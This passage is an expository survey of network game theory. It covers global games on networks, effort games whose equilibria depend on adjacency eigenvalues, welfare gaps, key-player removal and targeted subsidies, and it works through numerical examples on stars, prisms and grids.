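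Morris cites a 1998 result by Peyton Young that a population can switch to an action quickly if every player belongs to a small, close-knit group. Each group can switch through its own members' mistakes, without the action spreading from other groups, so the wait depends on the size of the groups rather than the size of the population. Cohesion therefore helps a small group switch on its own, although it also blocks an action from spreading in from outside.

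### Small private doubts about payoffs

Uncertainty about payoffs can also select a single equilibrium. In a global game, which Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in 1993, each player has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of how good an action is. Leister, Zenou and Zhou (2021), in *Social Connectedness and Local Contagion*, put such a game on a network. In the notation used earlier for number thresholds, acting pays

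a × (number of active neighbours) − c + θ,

where θ is a common value that players do not know exactly. As the errors in their estimates shrink to zero, each player has a single cutoff and acts when θ is above it.

For almost every θ, the selected equilibrium is the one with the highest potential, as in Blume's process. If the members of a set S act, the potential is

a × (links inside S) − (c − θ) × (members of S).

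This is positive when a times the number of links per member is above c − θ. As θ rises, the first players to act are therefore the set with the most links per member. For later groups, links to players who already act also count. Everyone switches together exactly when no subgroup has more links per member than the whole network.

| Network | Links per member | Who switches together | Cutoff for θ |
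|---|---|---|---|
| Star with four leaves | 0.8 | Everybody | c − 0.8a |
| Two groups of four, one link between them | 1.625 | Everybody | c − 1.625a |
| Groups of five and four, one link between them | 1.89 | The five, then the four | c − 2a, then c − 1.75a |
| Group of four, each with one extra neighbour | 1.25 | The four, then the extra players | c − 1.5a, then c − a |

Each group of four has only 1.5 links per member on its own, compared with 1.625 for the whole network, so all eight players switch together, even though the connectors have more neighbours than the others. Leister and colleagues explain this through beliefs at the cutoff, where the probabilities that any two linked players assign to each other acting must sum to 1. The other members of a group give their connector a 62.5% chance of acting and one another a 50% chance. The connector gives each of them a 37.5% chance and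 the other connector a 50% chance. Every player therefore expects exactly 1.625 active neighbours.

A small change in one player's payoff shifts the cutoffs of that player and everyone who switches with them, but no one else's. If one of the eight players gains an extra 0.08 from acting, all eight cutoffs fall by 0.01. In the network with groups of five and four, a small subsidy to one of the five would not change the cutoff at which the four switch.

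If payoffs depend instead on the share of active neighbours, and players are otherwise identical, everyone switches together on every network. At the cutoff, each player expects half of their neighbours to act, so they all choose the risk-dominant action. Leister and colleagues acknowledge Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz's general criticism of global games, that other small departures from certainty can select other equilibria.

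Players with very accurate information may still fail to coordinate if they are unsure what their neighbours know. *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang, 2026) studies a risky action that succeeds only if conditions are good and all of a player's neighbours also take it. Each player has a signal about conditions that is correct with probability p, and sees the signals of everyone within r steps. A player takes the action only if they believe it will succeed with probability at least q.

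On a line, if q is above p, nobody takes the risky action, however large r is. A player who sees only bad signals plays safe. The next player along sees all but one of the signals the first player sees. If these shared signals are all bad, there is at least a 1 − p chance that the unseen one is bad too, and then the first player plays safe. The next player is therefore not confident enough to take the risky action either. The same reasoning continues along the line, one new signal at a time, until it rules out the risky action even for a player who sees only good signals.

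On a square grid, a neighbour sees many signals that the player does not, and the average of those signals becomes predictable as r grows. For any q below 1, there is then an equilibrium in which each player is very likely to take the risk when conditions are good. This reverses Morris's ranking, in which an action spreads more easily along a line than across a grid where each player has four neighbours.

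## Continuous effort and the eigenvalues of the network

Students choose how many hours to study, and firms choose how much to produce. If each player's best effort rises or falls in proportion to the neighbours' total effort, much of what happens in equilibrium depends on the network's largest and lowest eigenvalues, which we can calculate from the network alone.

### The game

Each player i chooses an effort xᵢ of zero or more. Let sᵢ be the total effort of i's neighbours. The payoff is

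- xᵢ − xᵢ²/2 + βxᵢsᵢ with complements,
- xᵢ − xᵢ²/2 − δxᵢsᵢ with substitutes.

A player with no neighbours chooses an effort of 1. With neighbours, the best response is 1 + βsᵢ for complements and max{0, 1 − δsᵢ} for substitutes. If β is 0.2, for example, a student studies 12 minutes more for each extra hour that a friend studies.

The formula for substitutes also gives the best response in the public goods game when a neighbour's unit of effort is worth only δ of a player's own. Bramoullé and colleagues show that firms selling similar products respond to one another in the same way. The two games therefore have the same equilibria, even though a neighbour's effort helps a player in the public goods game and a rival's output hurts a firm.

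### What an eigenvalue is

An eigenvector of the adjacency matrix G assigns each player a number such that multiplying it by a common factor gives the sum of the neighbours' numbers. This factor, which is the same for every player, is the corresponding eigenvalue.

If the hub of a star with four leaves has the number 2 and each leaf has 1, summing the neighbors' numbers gives 4 for the hub and 2 for each leaf. Every number has doubled, so 2 is an eigenvalue. If the hub has −2 instead, the sums are 4 for the hub and −2 for each leaf. Every number has been multiplied by −2, so −2 is also an eigenvalue. The other three eigenvalues are 0.

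The largest eigenvalue always lies between the smallest and largest degree in the network. If everyone has k neighbours, it is k.

### Effort as a count of walks

With complements, the equilibrium efforts satisfy x = **1** + βGx, where x is the list of efforts and **1** is a list of ones. Moving βGx to the left gives

x = (I − βG)⁻¹**1**,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If β times the largest eigenvalue is below 1, this equals the sum

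x = **1** + βG**1** + β²G²**1** + β³G³**1** + …

Entry i of Gᵏ**1** is the number of walks of k steps that start at player i, where a walk is a route along links that may visit the same player more than once. A player's effort is therefore the number of walks that start at that player, with each extra step discounted by β. The sociologist Phillip Bonacich proposed this kind of count in 1987 as a measure of how central a person is in a network. Bramoullé and Kranton credit Coralio Ballester, Antoni Calvó-Armengol and Yves Zenou with first connecting this measure, Bonacich centrality, to equilibrium effort, in 2006.

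The numbers of walks with zero to four steps are 1, 4, 4, 16 and 16 from the hub of the star, and 1, 1, 4, 4 and 16 from a leaf. With β = 0.2, the discounted sums over walks of all lengths are 15/7 (about 2.14) for the hub and 10/7 (about 1.43) for each leaf. These efforts are best responses to each other, since 1 + 0.2 × 4 × 10/7 = 15/7 and 1 + 0.2 × 15/7 = 10/7.

### What happens past the limit

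The star's largest eigenvalue is 2, so the sum is finite only if β is below 0.5. Efforts grow very large near this limit. At β = 0.49, the hub's effort is about 75 and each leaf's is about 38.

There is no equilibrium when β is 0.5 or above. If we weight efforts by the eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue, the hub's effort counts twice and each leaf's once. In equilibrium, the weighted total W must satisfy W = 6 + 2βW, but when β is at least 0.5, the right-hand side is greater than W whatever the efforts are. The same argument works on any network, with the largest eigenvalue in place of 2.

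The theorem that supermodular games always have an equilibrium does not apply here, because it requires each player to have a highest possible action and effort in this game has no upper limit.

### A cap on effort

Effort usually has a limit. For example, nobody can study for more than 24 hours a day. With a cap L on effort, the best response becomes min{L, 1 + βsᵢ}, and the game is supermodular, with a least and a greatest equilibrium. *Network games under strategic complementarities* (Belhaj, Bramoullé and Deroïan, 2014) gives conditions under which the equilibrium is unique, and linear best responses meet them however large β is.

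Suppose instead that the least and greatest equilibria differed. Let t be the highest ratio, across players, of effort in the greatest equilibrium to effort in the least, and let i be a player with that ratio. Since t is above 1, player i is below the cap in the least equilibrium. Moving to the greatest equilibrium multiplies the total effort of i's neighbours by at most t, so it multiplies 1 + βsᵢ by less than t, because the 1 does not grow. Player i's ratio must then be less than t, which is a contradiction.

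The result covers all concave responses, in which each further unit of neighbours' effort adds no more to a player's effort than the previous unit did. Threshold games can have several equilibria because their players jump from inaction to action.

On the star with β = 0.6 and a cap of 3, the hub is at the cap and each leaf's effort is 2.8. Suppose the effort one leaf would make without neighbours rises from 1 to 1.1. Its actual effort rises to 2.9, but the hub cannot do more, so the other leaves do not respond. With β = 0.2 and no cap, the same change would raise that leaf's effort by 0.105, the hub's by 0.024 and each other leaf's by 0.005.

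A cap can also change who makes more effort. Suppose β is 0.1, Ann is linked to three people who have no other links, and Bob is linked to two hubs with ten leaves each. Without a cap, Bob's effort is 1.48 and Ann's is 1.34. With a cap of 1.5, the hubs make less effort, so Bob's falls to 1.30, while Ann's stays the same. An earlier version of *Network Games under Strategic Complementarities*, by Belhaj and colleagues, warns that effort may not follow centrality when network effects are large.

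*A note on Network Games with strategic complements* (Passacantando and Raciti, 2021) derives a formula that links effort to centrality even when some players are at the cap on effort. Capped players' effort is fixed, so changes spread only along walks between the other players.

### Substitutes and the lowest eigenvalue

With substitutes, a player who exerts more effort leads the neighbours to exert less, which leads their own neighbours to exert more. On a line of five players with δ = 0.3, the efforts from one end to the other are 0.84, 0.55, 0.67, 0.55 and 0.84. With complements and β = 0.3, they are 1.66, 2.19, 2.32, 2.19 and 1.66, so the middle player exerts the most effort.

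Bramoullé and colleagues analyse substitutes using the potential

P = (sum over players of xᵢ − xᵢ²/2) − δ × (sum over links of xᵢxⱼ).

In the quadratic game above, when one player changes effort, P changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff does. If P curves downward in every direction, it has a single peak, and that peak is the only equilibrium.

Eigenvalues measure this curvature. If everyone's effort changes by t times their number in an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the curved part of the change in P is

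−(t²/2) × (1 + δλ) × (sum of the squared numbers in the eigenvector).

This is negative if 1 + δλ is positive. That condition is hardest to meet for the lowest eigenvalue, which is negative on any network with links. The equilibrium is therefore unique if δ times the absolute value of the lowest eigenvalue is below 1. In the corresponding eigenvector, neighbours tend to have opposite signs, so some players do more while their neighbours do less, and each change reinforces the other.

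The lowest eigenvalue never exceeds the largest in absolute value. On a connected network, the two are equal in absolute value exactly when the network is bipartite, where renaming one side's actions turns substitutes into complements. On other networks they can be very different. For example, on a complete network of 100 players, the largest eigenvalue is 99 and the lowest is −1. With complements and no cap on effort, an equilibrium exists on this network only if β is below 1/99, but with substitutes the equilibrium is unique for every δ below 1.

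An inactive player, one who exerts zero effort, stays at zero after a small disturbance if their neighbours provide more than enough. If this holds for every inactive player, stability depends only on the links between active players. The equilibrium is then stable under gradual adjustment exactly when δ times the absolute value of the lowest eigenvalue of the network of active players is below 1.

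At any equilibrium, the potential P equals half of total effort. Adding a link or raising δ never increases P for any given list of efforts, so it cannot raise the highest total effort possible in equilibrium, although some players may exert more effort.

### Two networks with three links each

Bramoullé and colleagues compare two networks of six players in which everyone has three neighbours. One is a complete bipartite network with three players on each side. The other, the prism, consists of two triangles, with each corner of one linked to the matching corner of the other. For any δ, both networks have an equilibrium in which every player makes an effort of 1/(1 + 3δ).

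The bipartite network has a lowest eigenvalue of −3, so this shared effort is stable only if δ is below 1/3. The prism's lowest eigenvalue is −2, so shared effort there is stable up to δ = 1/2.

If one player on the bipartite network raises their effort slightly, all three neighbours want to reduce theirs. The neighbours have no links to one another, so each cuts back by the full amount. On the prism, two of the three neighbours are linked. When one of them cuts back, the other has less reason to do the same, so the total reduction is smaller.

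At δ = 0.4, suppose everyone on one side of the bipartite network exerts 0.01 more than the shared effort and everyone on the other side exerts 0.01 less. Their best responses differ from the shared effort by 0.012 in the same directions, so the gap between the sides grows. On the prism, the corresponding disturbance raises effort by 0.01 at one corner of a triangle and lowers it by 0.01 at another, with the signs reversed in the other triangle. These players' best responses differ from the shared effort by only 0.008, so the disturbance dies out.

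The lowest eigenvalue tends to be further below zero when most links run between two groups and few run within them. For any division of n players into two groups, its size is at least

(2/n) × (links between the groups − links within them).

For the two sides of the bipartite network, this gives (2/6) × 9 = 3, the exact value. Removing a link can therefore make an equilibrium harder to sustain. For example, removing one link from a triangle in the prism changes the lowest eigenvalue from −2 to about −2.22, so the condition guarantees a unique equilibrium only up to δ = 0.45.

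Bramoullé and colleagues apply this to research by eight firms in two towns, where each firm has three links to other firms. If every firm has two links in its own town and one to the other town, the lowest eigenvalue is −3. If half the firms in each town replace their distant link with another local one, the lowest eigenvalue rises to about −2.24. When δ is between 1/3 and about 0.45, research is therefore concentrated in a few firms in the first network but spread across firms in the second.

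The same test applies to games that mix complements and substitutes. In their model of crime, criminals compete for victims, but crime is less costly for people whose friends also commit it. In an example with two separate groups of three friends, all six people commit crime at a level of 0.041 each. Raising the cost of crime from 0.75 to 0.875 makes an equilibrium in which everyone commits crime equally unstable. In the stable equilibria, one group commits no crime and each member of the other commits slightly more than before, at 0.042. Total crime falls by about half.

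### From shared effort to all or nothing

As δ rises towards 1, more players stop making any effort. The table follows a stable equilibrium on the prism.

| δ | Active players and their efforts | Inactive players |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | All six, at 1/(1 + 3δ) | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.618 | Four in a line: the ends at 1/(1 + δ − δ²), the middle two at (1 − δ)/(1 + δ − δ²) | 2 |
| 0.618 to 1 | One player at full effort, and two linked players in the other triangle at 1/(1 + δ) each | 3 |

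A line of four active players becomes unstable when δ reaches about 0.618. *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* shows that when δ is between this value and 1, the active players in any stable equilibrium form separate groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else. In a group of k players, each makes an effort of 1/(1 + (k − 1)δ), so the group's total approaches one unit as δ approaches 1. At δ = 1, the group can divide that unit in any way, including having one player provide all of it, as in the specialised equilibria of the public goods game.

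On the four-leaf star, all players exert effort if δ < 1/4, with the hub at (1 − 4δ)/(1 − 4δ²) and each leaf at (1 − δ)/(1 − 4δ²). For 1/4 ≤ δ < 1, the only equilibrium has the hub at zero and the leaves at full effort. An equilibrium in which only the hub contributes requires δ = 1, because if δ were any lower, the hub's effort would be less useful to the leaves than their own, and they would want to add some themselves.

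The number of equilibria can grow quickly as δ rises. In a random network of 20 players, Bramoullé and colleagues found one equilibrium at δ = 0.15, three at 0.35 and 31 at 0.55. Two of the three equilibria at 0.35 were stable, as were seven of the 31 at 0.55.

### How long players take to settle

The same eigenvalue test holds when players revise one at a time in random order, according to *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*. Near a stable equilibrium, the distance to it is multiplied by about e^(−(1 + δλ)) each round, where λ is the lowest eigenvalue of the network of active players and a round is as many revisions as there are players. With shared effort on the prism, the distance shrinks by about 18% per round at δ = 0.4, but only 2% at δ = 0.49.

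Players can also spend a long time near efforts that are not an equilibrium. On a line of five with δ = 0.99, the only stable equilibrium has players 1, 3 and 5 at full effort. But players 1 and 2 may start by sharing the effort, and so may players 4 and 5, while player 3 does nothing. Each of the four moves slowly towards an effort of 0.5025. At those levels, player 3 receives the equivalent of 0.995 units, slightly less than the one unit needed to stay inactive. Player 3 therefore starts making an effort only when the two pairs have almost settled, and then everyone has to adjust again. About 21% of 10,000 simulations on the line of five converged slowly in this way.

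Eigenvalues do not fully determine how players behave. The four-leaf star has the same eigenvalues as a cycle of four players plus a fifth player who has no links. On the star, the equilibrium is unique for every δ below 1, and players usually reach it quickly. On the cycle, either pair of opposite players can exert all the effort once δ is above 1/2, and players take much longer to settle when δ is near 1/2.

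### One-way links and unequal players

The potential exists only if each link affects both players equally, or if payoffs can be rescaled to make the effects equal. For one-way links, Bramoullé and colleagues give a sufficient condition for uniqueness, which is that the adjacency matrix passes the lowest-eigenvalue test after each pair of opposite entries is replaced with their average.

*Public Goods in Networks* (Bervoets and Makihara, 2025) allows one-way links of different strengths and lets players differ in their needs, meaning the effort each would make alone. It uses a known result that the equilibrium is unique for every possible list of needs exactly when I + δG is a P-matrix, which means that the submatrix for every group of players has a positive determinant. On the one-way cycle of three, these determinants are 1 for single players and pairs and 1 + δ³ for all three, so the equilibrium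 is always unique.

With two-way links of equal strength, the P-matrix condition is the same as the lowest-eigenvalue condition. The star can have a unique equilibrium beyond δ = 1/2 because its players have equal needs. If instead the hub needs 2 units and each leaf needs 1, there are three equilibria at δ = 0.6. Only the hub makes an effort in one, only the leaves do in another, and everybody does in the third, which is unstable.

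Bervoets and Makihara also found that increasing an inactive player's need can reduce total effort. At δ = 0.4 on the star, the hub is inactive and the four leaves provide 1 unit each. If the hub's need rises from 1 to 2, its effort rises to 1.11, but each leaf's effort falls to 0.56 and the total falls from 4 to 3.33. A policy that encourages free riders to contribute can therefore lower total effort.

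### Curved responses

Linear best responses do not by themselves imply quadratic payoffs. In *A Theory of Network Games Part I*, Root and Sadler (2026) identify the standard model's other assumptions about incentives. The influence of one neighbour must not depend on what another does, and neighbours' efforts must substitute for each other at a constant rate. Players must also satisfy midpoint indifference, which means that if effort x is best against one list of neighbours' actions and effort y is best against another, the player is indifferent between x and y when the neighbours' actions are halfway between the two lists.

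Root and Sadler cite 2024 research by Vincent Boucher and colleagues, which found that assuming linear peer effects can lead to serious policy errors when the true effects are nonlinear. For smooth potential games with nonlinear responses, Bramoullé and colleagues suggest approximating the responses as linear near an equilibrium. This usually shows correctly whether that equilibrium is stable, but not whether other equilibria exist further away.

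*Quantile Peer Effect Models* (2025) extends the uniqueness conditions to a model in which people respond to quantiles of their neighbours' outcomes, such as the median, instead of the total. The equilibrium is unique on any network if the absolute sizes of these effects add up to less than 1. This is because a quantile never changes by more than the largest change in any one outcome, so repeated responses from different starting points converge to the same outcomes.

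*Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions* (2025) approximates very large networks with a continuum of players. Its condition for a unique equilibrium again uses the largest eigenvalue, multiplied by a bound on how strongly others affect a player's incentives. The product must be smaller than a measure of how quickly the player's own marginal payoff falls.

### Large effects

When δ is too large for the lowest-eigenvalue condition to guarantee a unique equilibrium, the condition does not identify who will be active. To find every equilibrium, Bramoullé and colleagues check each possible set of active players, about a million sets for 20 players. For each set, they calculate the efforts that no one in the set would want to change, then check that these efforts are positive and that everyone outside the set would choose zero.

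Bramoullé and Kranton note that there are few general results on how a player's position determines effort when effects are this large. One exception applies when every neighbour of player A, other than player B, is also a neighbour of B. If δ is below 1, A exerts at least as much effort as B in every equilibrium with substitutes. With complements and a cap on effort, A exerts no more than B.

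## Welfare when actions are complements

When actions are complements, players can lose welfare in two ways. They may fail to coordinate, settling in one equilibrium when everybody would prefer another. They may also make too little effort even in the best equilibrium, because each player ignores how their effort benefits neighbours. A temporary intervention can be enough to end a coordination failure, but players go back to making too little effort as soon as the planner stops paying them for more.

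### Which equilibrium players prefer

If higher actions by others never make a player worse off, every player likes the greatest equilibrium at least as much as any other, and the least equilibrium no more than any other. Vives and Vravosinos credit this result to Milgrom and Roberts and to a 1990 article by Vives.

The proof has two steps. Let a player choose x and the others y in some equilibrium, and let them choose x′ and y′ in the greatest one. Then

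u(x, y) ≤ u(x, y′) ≤ u(x′, y′).

The first inequality holds because the others' actions are at least as high in y′ as in y, which cannot hurt the player. The second holds because x′ is a best response to y′.

The same argument ranks any two equilibria if one is above the other, but it does not rank equilibria that are not comparable. On Neary's six-player tree, for example, players 4 and 5 act in one of the two middle equilibria and players 1 and 6 act in the other. If inactive players get nothing and active ones gain, each pair prefers the equilibrium in which it acts.

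The ranking can fail when higher actions hurt others. *Targeting Interventions in Networks* (Galeotti, Golub and Goyal, 2017) gives the example of adolescents, who are more inclined to smoke if their friends do but are also harmed by their friends' smoking. Take the threshold game on the four-leaf star with a = 1 and c = 0.5, and subtract γ from each player's payoff for every other player who acts. This doesn't affect anyone's choice, so everybody acting and nobody acting are still the two equilibria. With γ = 1, the hub gets −0.5 and each leaf −3.5 when everybody acts, so all five prefer the equilibrium in which nobody does. With γ = 0.5, the hub gets 1.5 and each leaf −1.5 when everybody acts, so the hub prefers that equilibrium and the leaves prefer the one in which nobody acts.

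### Moving players to the greatest equilibrium

Without the harm to others, welfare on this star is 5.5 when everybody acts and 0 when nobody does. One active leaf can be enough to move the players from the equilibrium where nobody acts to the one where everybody does, so a planner only has to pay a single leaf to act until the hub joins.

*Optimal Targeting in Super-Modular Games* studies how few players a planner must seed in this way. If players act when at least half of their neighbours do, a complete network needs about half of its players as seeds, as explained earlier, but a ten-by-ten grid needs only 10, placed along a diagonal. Each player next to the diagonal has two active neighbours out of at most four, so the action spreads one diagonal at a time.

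On a complete network, it is always optimal to seed the players with the highest thresholds, meaning those who need the most active neighbours before they join. Every seed has the same influence, and players with lower thresholds can join later without being seeded. Suppose five players have thresholds of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4. Seeding the player with threshold 1 brings in nobody else, but seeding a player with threshold 4 brings in all the others one after another.

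On other networks, finding the smallest set of seeds is NP-complete, even if everyone follows the majority rule. The proof again builds a network from a logical formula, with a "true" and a "false" player for each variable, and the planner has only enough seeds for one of the two. Each clause has a player whose four neighbours are the players for its three statements and one extra player, whom the planner also seeds. The clause's player needs two active neighbours, so at least one of the three statements must be true. The action reaches everybody exactly when the planner's choices make the formula true.

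Adding seeds one at a time, each where it has the largest immediate effect, can also work badly. Suppose everyone in the two groups of four joined by one link needs two active neighbours. No single seed converts anybody else, so the method has no basis for choosing the first one, even though three well-placed seeds convert all eight players.

In 2003, David Kempe, Jon Kleinberg and Éva Tardos studied the related problem of reaching as many people as possible with a fixed number of seeds. They assumed random thresholds, so each additional seed adds less on average, and choosing seeds one at a time achieves at least about 63% of the best possible spread. *Optimal Targeting* points out that these diminishing returns disappear when thresholds are fixed. It proposes a random search instead, which starts with everyone as a seed and removes or restores players one at a time, always keeping enough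 seeds to convert everybody. As restorations become rarer, the search spends almost all its time at the smallest sets that convert everybody.

### Too little effort in the best equilibrium

The game with continuous effort and no cap has at most one equilibrium, so there is no coordination failure, but players still do too little. Each player's payoff is again

x − x²/2 + βxs,

where x is the player's effort and s is the total effort of the neighbours. In equilibrium x = 1 + βs, so the payoff is x(1 + βs) − x²/2 = x²/2, as Corbo, Calvó-Armengol and Parkes (2007) show in *The Importance of Network Topology in Local Contribution Games*.

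Each link adds βxᵢxⱼ to the payoffs of both players. A player choosing effort counts only their own gain, but a planner who maximises welfare counts both, so the planner's condition is x = 1 + 2βs. Belhaj, Bervoets and Deroïan (2016), in *Efficient networks in games with local complementarities*, conclude that the optimal efforts are the equilibrium efforts of a game in which β is twice as large. Substituting the planner's condition into the payoff gives x/2, so welfare at the optimum is half of total effort.

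The table compares the two outcomes on the four-leaf star with β = 0.2.

| | Hub's effort | Each leaf's effort | Hub's payoff | Each leaf's payoff | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 2.14 | 1.43 | 2.30 | 1.02 | 6.38 |
| Optimum | 7.22 | 3.89 | 3.61 | 1.94 | 11.39 |

Everyone is better off at the optimum here, but not when β = 0.05. In that case, moving to the optimum lowers the hub's payoff from 0.735 to 0.729, because the hub loses more from the extra effort it makes for the four leaves than it gains from theirs.

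A planner could reach the optimum by paying players for the benefit that each unit of effort brings to their neighbours. With β = 0.2, the planner would pay the hub 3.11 per unit and each leaf 1.44 per unit. The payments would total 44.9, about nine times the gain in welfare. If the money comes from taxes on the same players, it is not lost, but a planner with a limited budget could not afford this scheme.

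The gap between equilibrium and optimal welfare widens as the network's largest eigenvalue grows. If everyone has k neighbours, this eigenvalue is k, and welfare per player is 1/(2(1 − βk)²) in equilibrium and 1/(2(1 − 2βk)) at the optimum. For β = 0.1, the values are as follows.

| Neighbours per player | Equilibrium effort | Optimal effort | Equilibrium welfare per player | Optimal welfare per player |
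|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.43 | 2.50 | 1.02 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 5.00 | 1.39 | 2.50 |

With five neighbours, equilibrium effort is 2, but there is no limit to the welfare the planner could achieve unless effort has a cap.

On any network, the gap is a sum with one term for each eigenvector. For an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, scaled so that its squared entries add up to 1, let m be the sum of its entries and let y = βλ. Its term is

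m²y² / (2(1 − y)²(1 − 2y)).

The term for the largest eigenvalue grows without limit as y approaches 1/2. On the star with β = 0.2, it accounts for 5.00 of the total gap of 5.01.

### Which networks give the most welfare

Belhaj and colleagues show that if a planner can arrange a given number of links but cannot choose efforts, the best network is always nested. In a nested network, anyone linked to a player is also linked to every other player with at least as many neighbours as that player, so the best-connected players are linked to everyone who has any links.

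The proof starts with two players, j and k, where k makes at least as much effort as j, and transfers to k every neighbour that j has and k lacks. If j and k are not linked, k's effort at first rises by as much as j's falls. Because payoffs depend on the square of effort, k gains more than j loses. The transferred neighbours are now linked to a player who works at least as hard as j did, so they do not reduce their efforts, and later adjustments can only raise efforts further. Total payoffs therefore rise, and only nested networks leave no such transfer to make.

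Moving one link to a player with higher effort can lower welfare, because the player who loses the link works less, which also hurts that player's remaining neighbours. Belhaj and colleagues describe a network of 25 players in which such a move raises total effort but lowers welfare.

With five players and four links, there are only two nested networks, the star and a triangle with a fourth player attached to one corner. The table compares their equilibrium welfare with that of two non-nested networks.

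| Network | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 3.69 | 6.38 |
| Triangle with a fourth player attached, fifth player alone | 3.67 | 6.47 |
| Cycle of four, fifth player alone | 3.63 | 6.06 |
| Line | 3.57 | 5.61 |

When β is small, short walks matter most, and the star has more two-step walks than any of the others. When β is larger, longer walks matter too, and the triangle with a fourth player has more of these because its largest eigenvalue is 2.17, compared with 2 for the star. Simulations by Belhaj and colleagues on networks of up to 24 players show a similar pattern when links are scarce, with networks built around a few hubs doing best for low β and those built around one fully linked group doing best for high β. With an intermediate number of links, the best network can be a more complicated mixture of the two.

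If every link costs the same and the planner can choose how many to build, the best network is either complete or empty, because the last links add the most welfare. With five players and β = 0.1, welfare before link costs is 2.5 in the empty network and 6.94 in the complete one, so the planner should build all ten links if each costs less than about 0.44 and none if each costs more.

### The key player

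Sometimes the planner wants less of an activity, such as crime, and can remove one player. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, call the player whose removal reduces total effort the most the key player. Removing player i lowers total effort by

bᵢ² / mᵢᵢ,

where bᵢ is i's equilibrium effort and mᵢᵢ is the discounted number of walks that start and end at i, including the walk of zero steps. This is the discounted number of all walks in the network that pass through i, and removing i destroys exactly those walks.

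The key player is not always the one who makes the most effort. Suppose there are two groups of five players, and each player is linked to everyone else in their group. One more player, the bridge, is linked to two members of each group. The table shows how much effort the bridge and one of these four contacts make, and how much total effort falls if either leaves.

| β | Bridge's effort | Contact's effort | Fall if the bridge leaves | Fall if a contact leaves |
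|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 2.92 | 3.28 |
| 0.2 | 8.33 | 9.17 | 41.67 | 40.33 |

Each contact makes more effort than the bridge in both cases. But the bridge is the key player when β = 0.2, because longer walks then count for more and every walk between the two groups passes through it.

A policymaker who can offer a contract to only one player needs the same kind of information. According to research summarised on the Aix-Marseille School of Economics' page for Frédéric Deroïan, whenever best responses are linear, the policymaker can identify the best player from each player's Bonacich centrality and a centrality based on walks that return to that player.

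If the activity is beneficial, the formula gives the loss from a player's departure, but it does not determine how the planner should rearrange links. In a nine-player example, Belhaj and colleagues found that the best move is to take two links from the key player and give them to another player.

### Whom to subsidise

Galeotti and colleagues study a planner who can change the effort each player would make alone, which is 1 in the examples above. The planner has a budget C, and the squares of the changes must add up to at most C. Large changes to one player are therefore expensive, and it usually pays to spread the budget. (If the cost were proportional to the size of each change, the planner would put everything on a single player.)

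They break each intervention into patterns given by the network's eigenvectors. If the planner changes players' incentives in proportion to an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, each player's equilibrium effort changes by 1/(1 − βλ) times the change in their incentive. For substitutes, the factor is 1/(1 + δλ). On the four-leaf star, the factors are as follows.

| Change in incentives | Complements, β = 0.2 | Substitutes, δ = 0.2 |
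|---|---|---|
| Hub up by 2, each leaf up by 1 | 1.67 | 0.71 |
| One leaf up by 1, another down by 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hub down by 2, each leaf up by 1 | 0.71 | 1.67 |

With complements, the planner gains most by following the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, in which all changes have the same sign. If two neighbours both want to do more, each encourages the other. On the star, with a budget of C = 1, this pattern raises welfare from 6.38 to 13.66. An equal change for everyone raises it to 13.36, and spending the whole budget on the hub raises it to only 11.11.

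With substitutes, raising the incentives of two neighbours is partly wasteful, because each one's extra effort discourages the other. The best pattern is therefore the eigenvector with the lowest eigenvalue, in which neighbours tend to have opposite signs, so the changes reinforce each other. This applies, for example, to competing firms whose total profits depend on the squares of their efforts.

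The best intervention also depends on players' initial incentives, but less so as the budget grows. With a large enough budget, using only the best pattern achieves almost all of the possible welfare. The budget needed depends on the gap between the best pattern's eigenvalue and the next. In the two groups of four joined by one link, with β = 0.2, the pattern that raises everyone has a factor of 2.95, and one that raises one group and lowers the other has a factor of 2.26. Because these factors are fairly close, a planner with a small budget may spend more on the group that starts with stronger incentives.

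### Subsidising effort or links

A government can pay firms to do research or to collaborate with one another. *Network Interventions* (Dasaratha and Shah, 2026) compares the two policies when players choose the strength of their own links, with both subsidies measured in money. Let s be the value a player gets from a link, apart from any effect on effort. If s is zero or positive, the best policy never subsidises the link. If s is negative, the best policy subsidises the efforts of two linked players only if it also subsidises their link.

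The reason is that effort subsidies also strengthen links, because a link is more valuable when both players work harder. Suppose the planner does not yet subsidise the link between i and j, and that spending a little more on the effort of either one has the same return. Ignoring the effect on the cost of other subsidies, the return from spending on the link is that return multiplied by

βxᵢxⱼ / (βxᵢxⱼ + s).

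This is at most 1 when s is zero or positive, because part of the link subsidy then pays for a connection the players would want anyway. It is above 1 when s is negative.

The conclusion reverses if players form links without considering how those links affect later effort. Dasaratha and Shah show that when links are valuable enough in themselves, the planner should subsidise only links. Strengthening an already dense network then has very large returns, which the players do not take into account.

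### Inequality between hubs and other players

Equilibrium payoffs are proportional to the square of effort, so payoffs vary more across players than efforts do. On the star with β = 0.2, the hub exerts 1.5 times a leaf's effort and gets 2.25 times its payoff. As β approaches its limit of 0.5, efforts approach the proportions of the first eigenvector, and the hub's payoff approaches four times a leaf's.

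Targeted subsidies can increase this inequality. If the planner follows the best pattern for complements, the hub's payoff is 2.7 times a leaf's when the budget is 1, and the ratio approaches 4 as the budget grows. At the full optimum, where the planner chooses everyone's effort directly, the ratio is only 1.86, because each player's payoff is then proportional to effort rather than to its square.

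Kor and Zhou (2022), in *Welfare and Distributional Effects of Joint Intervention in Networks*, let the planner change the strength of links as well as incentives. This always gives at least as much welfare as changing incentives alone. If the budget is moderate and players start with little incentive of their own, the planner strengthens each link in proportion to the product of its two players' entries in the first eigenvector. Links between central players therefore grow the most, which can make payoffs more unequal than changing incentives alone would.

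This inequality disappears when the budget is very large. If actions are complements, the planner makes every link as strong as possible, so all players have the same position and payoff. If actions are substitutes, the best network is complete bipartite, with half the players on each side.

### When the planner does not know the network

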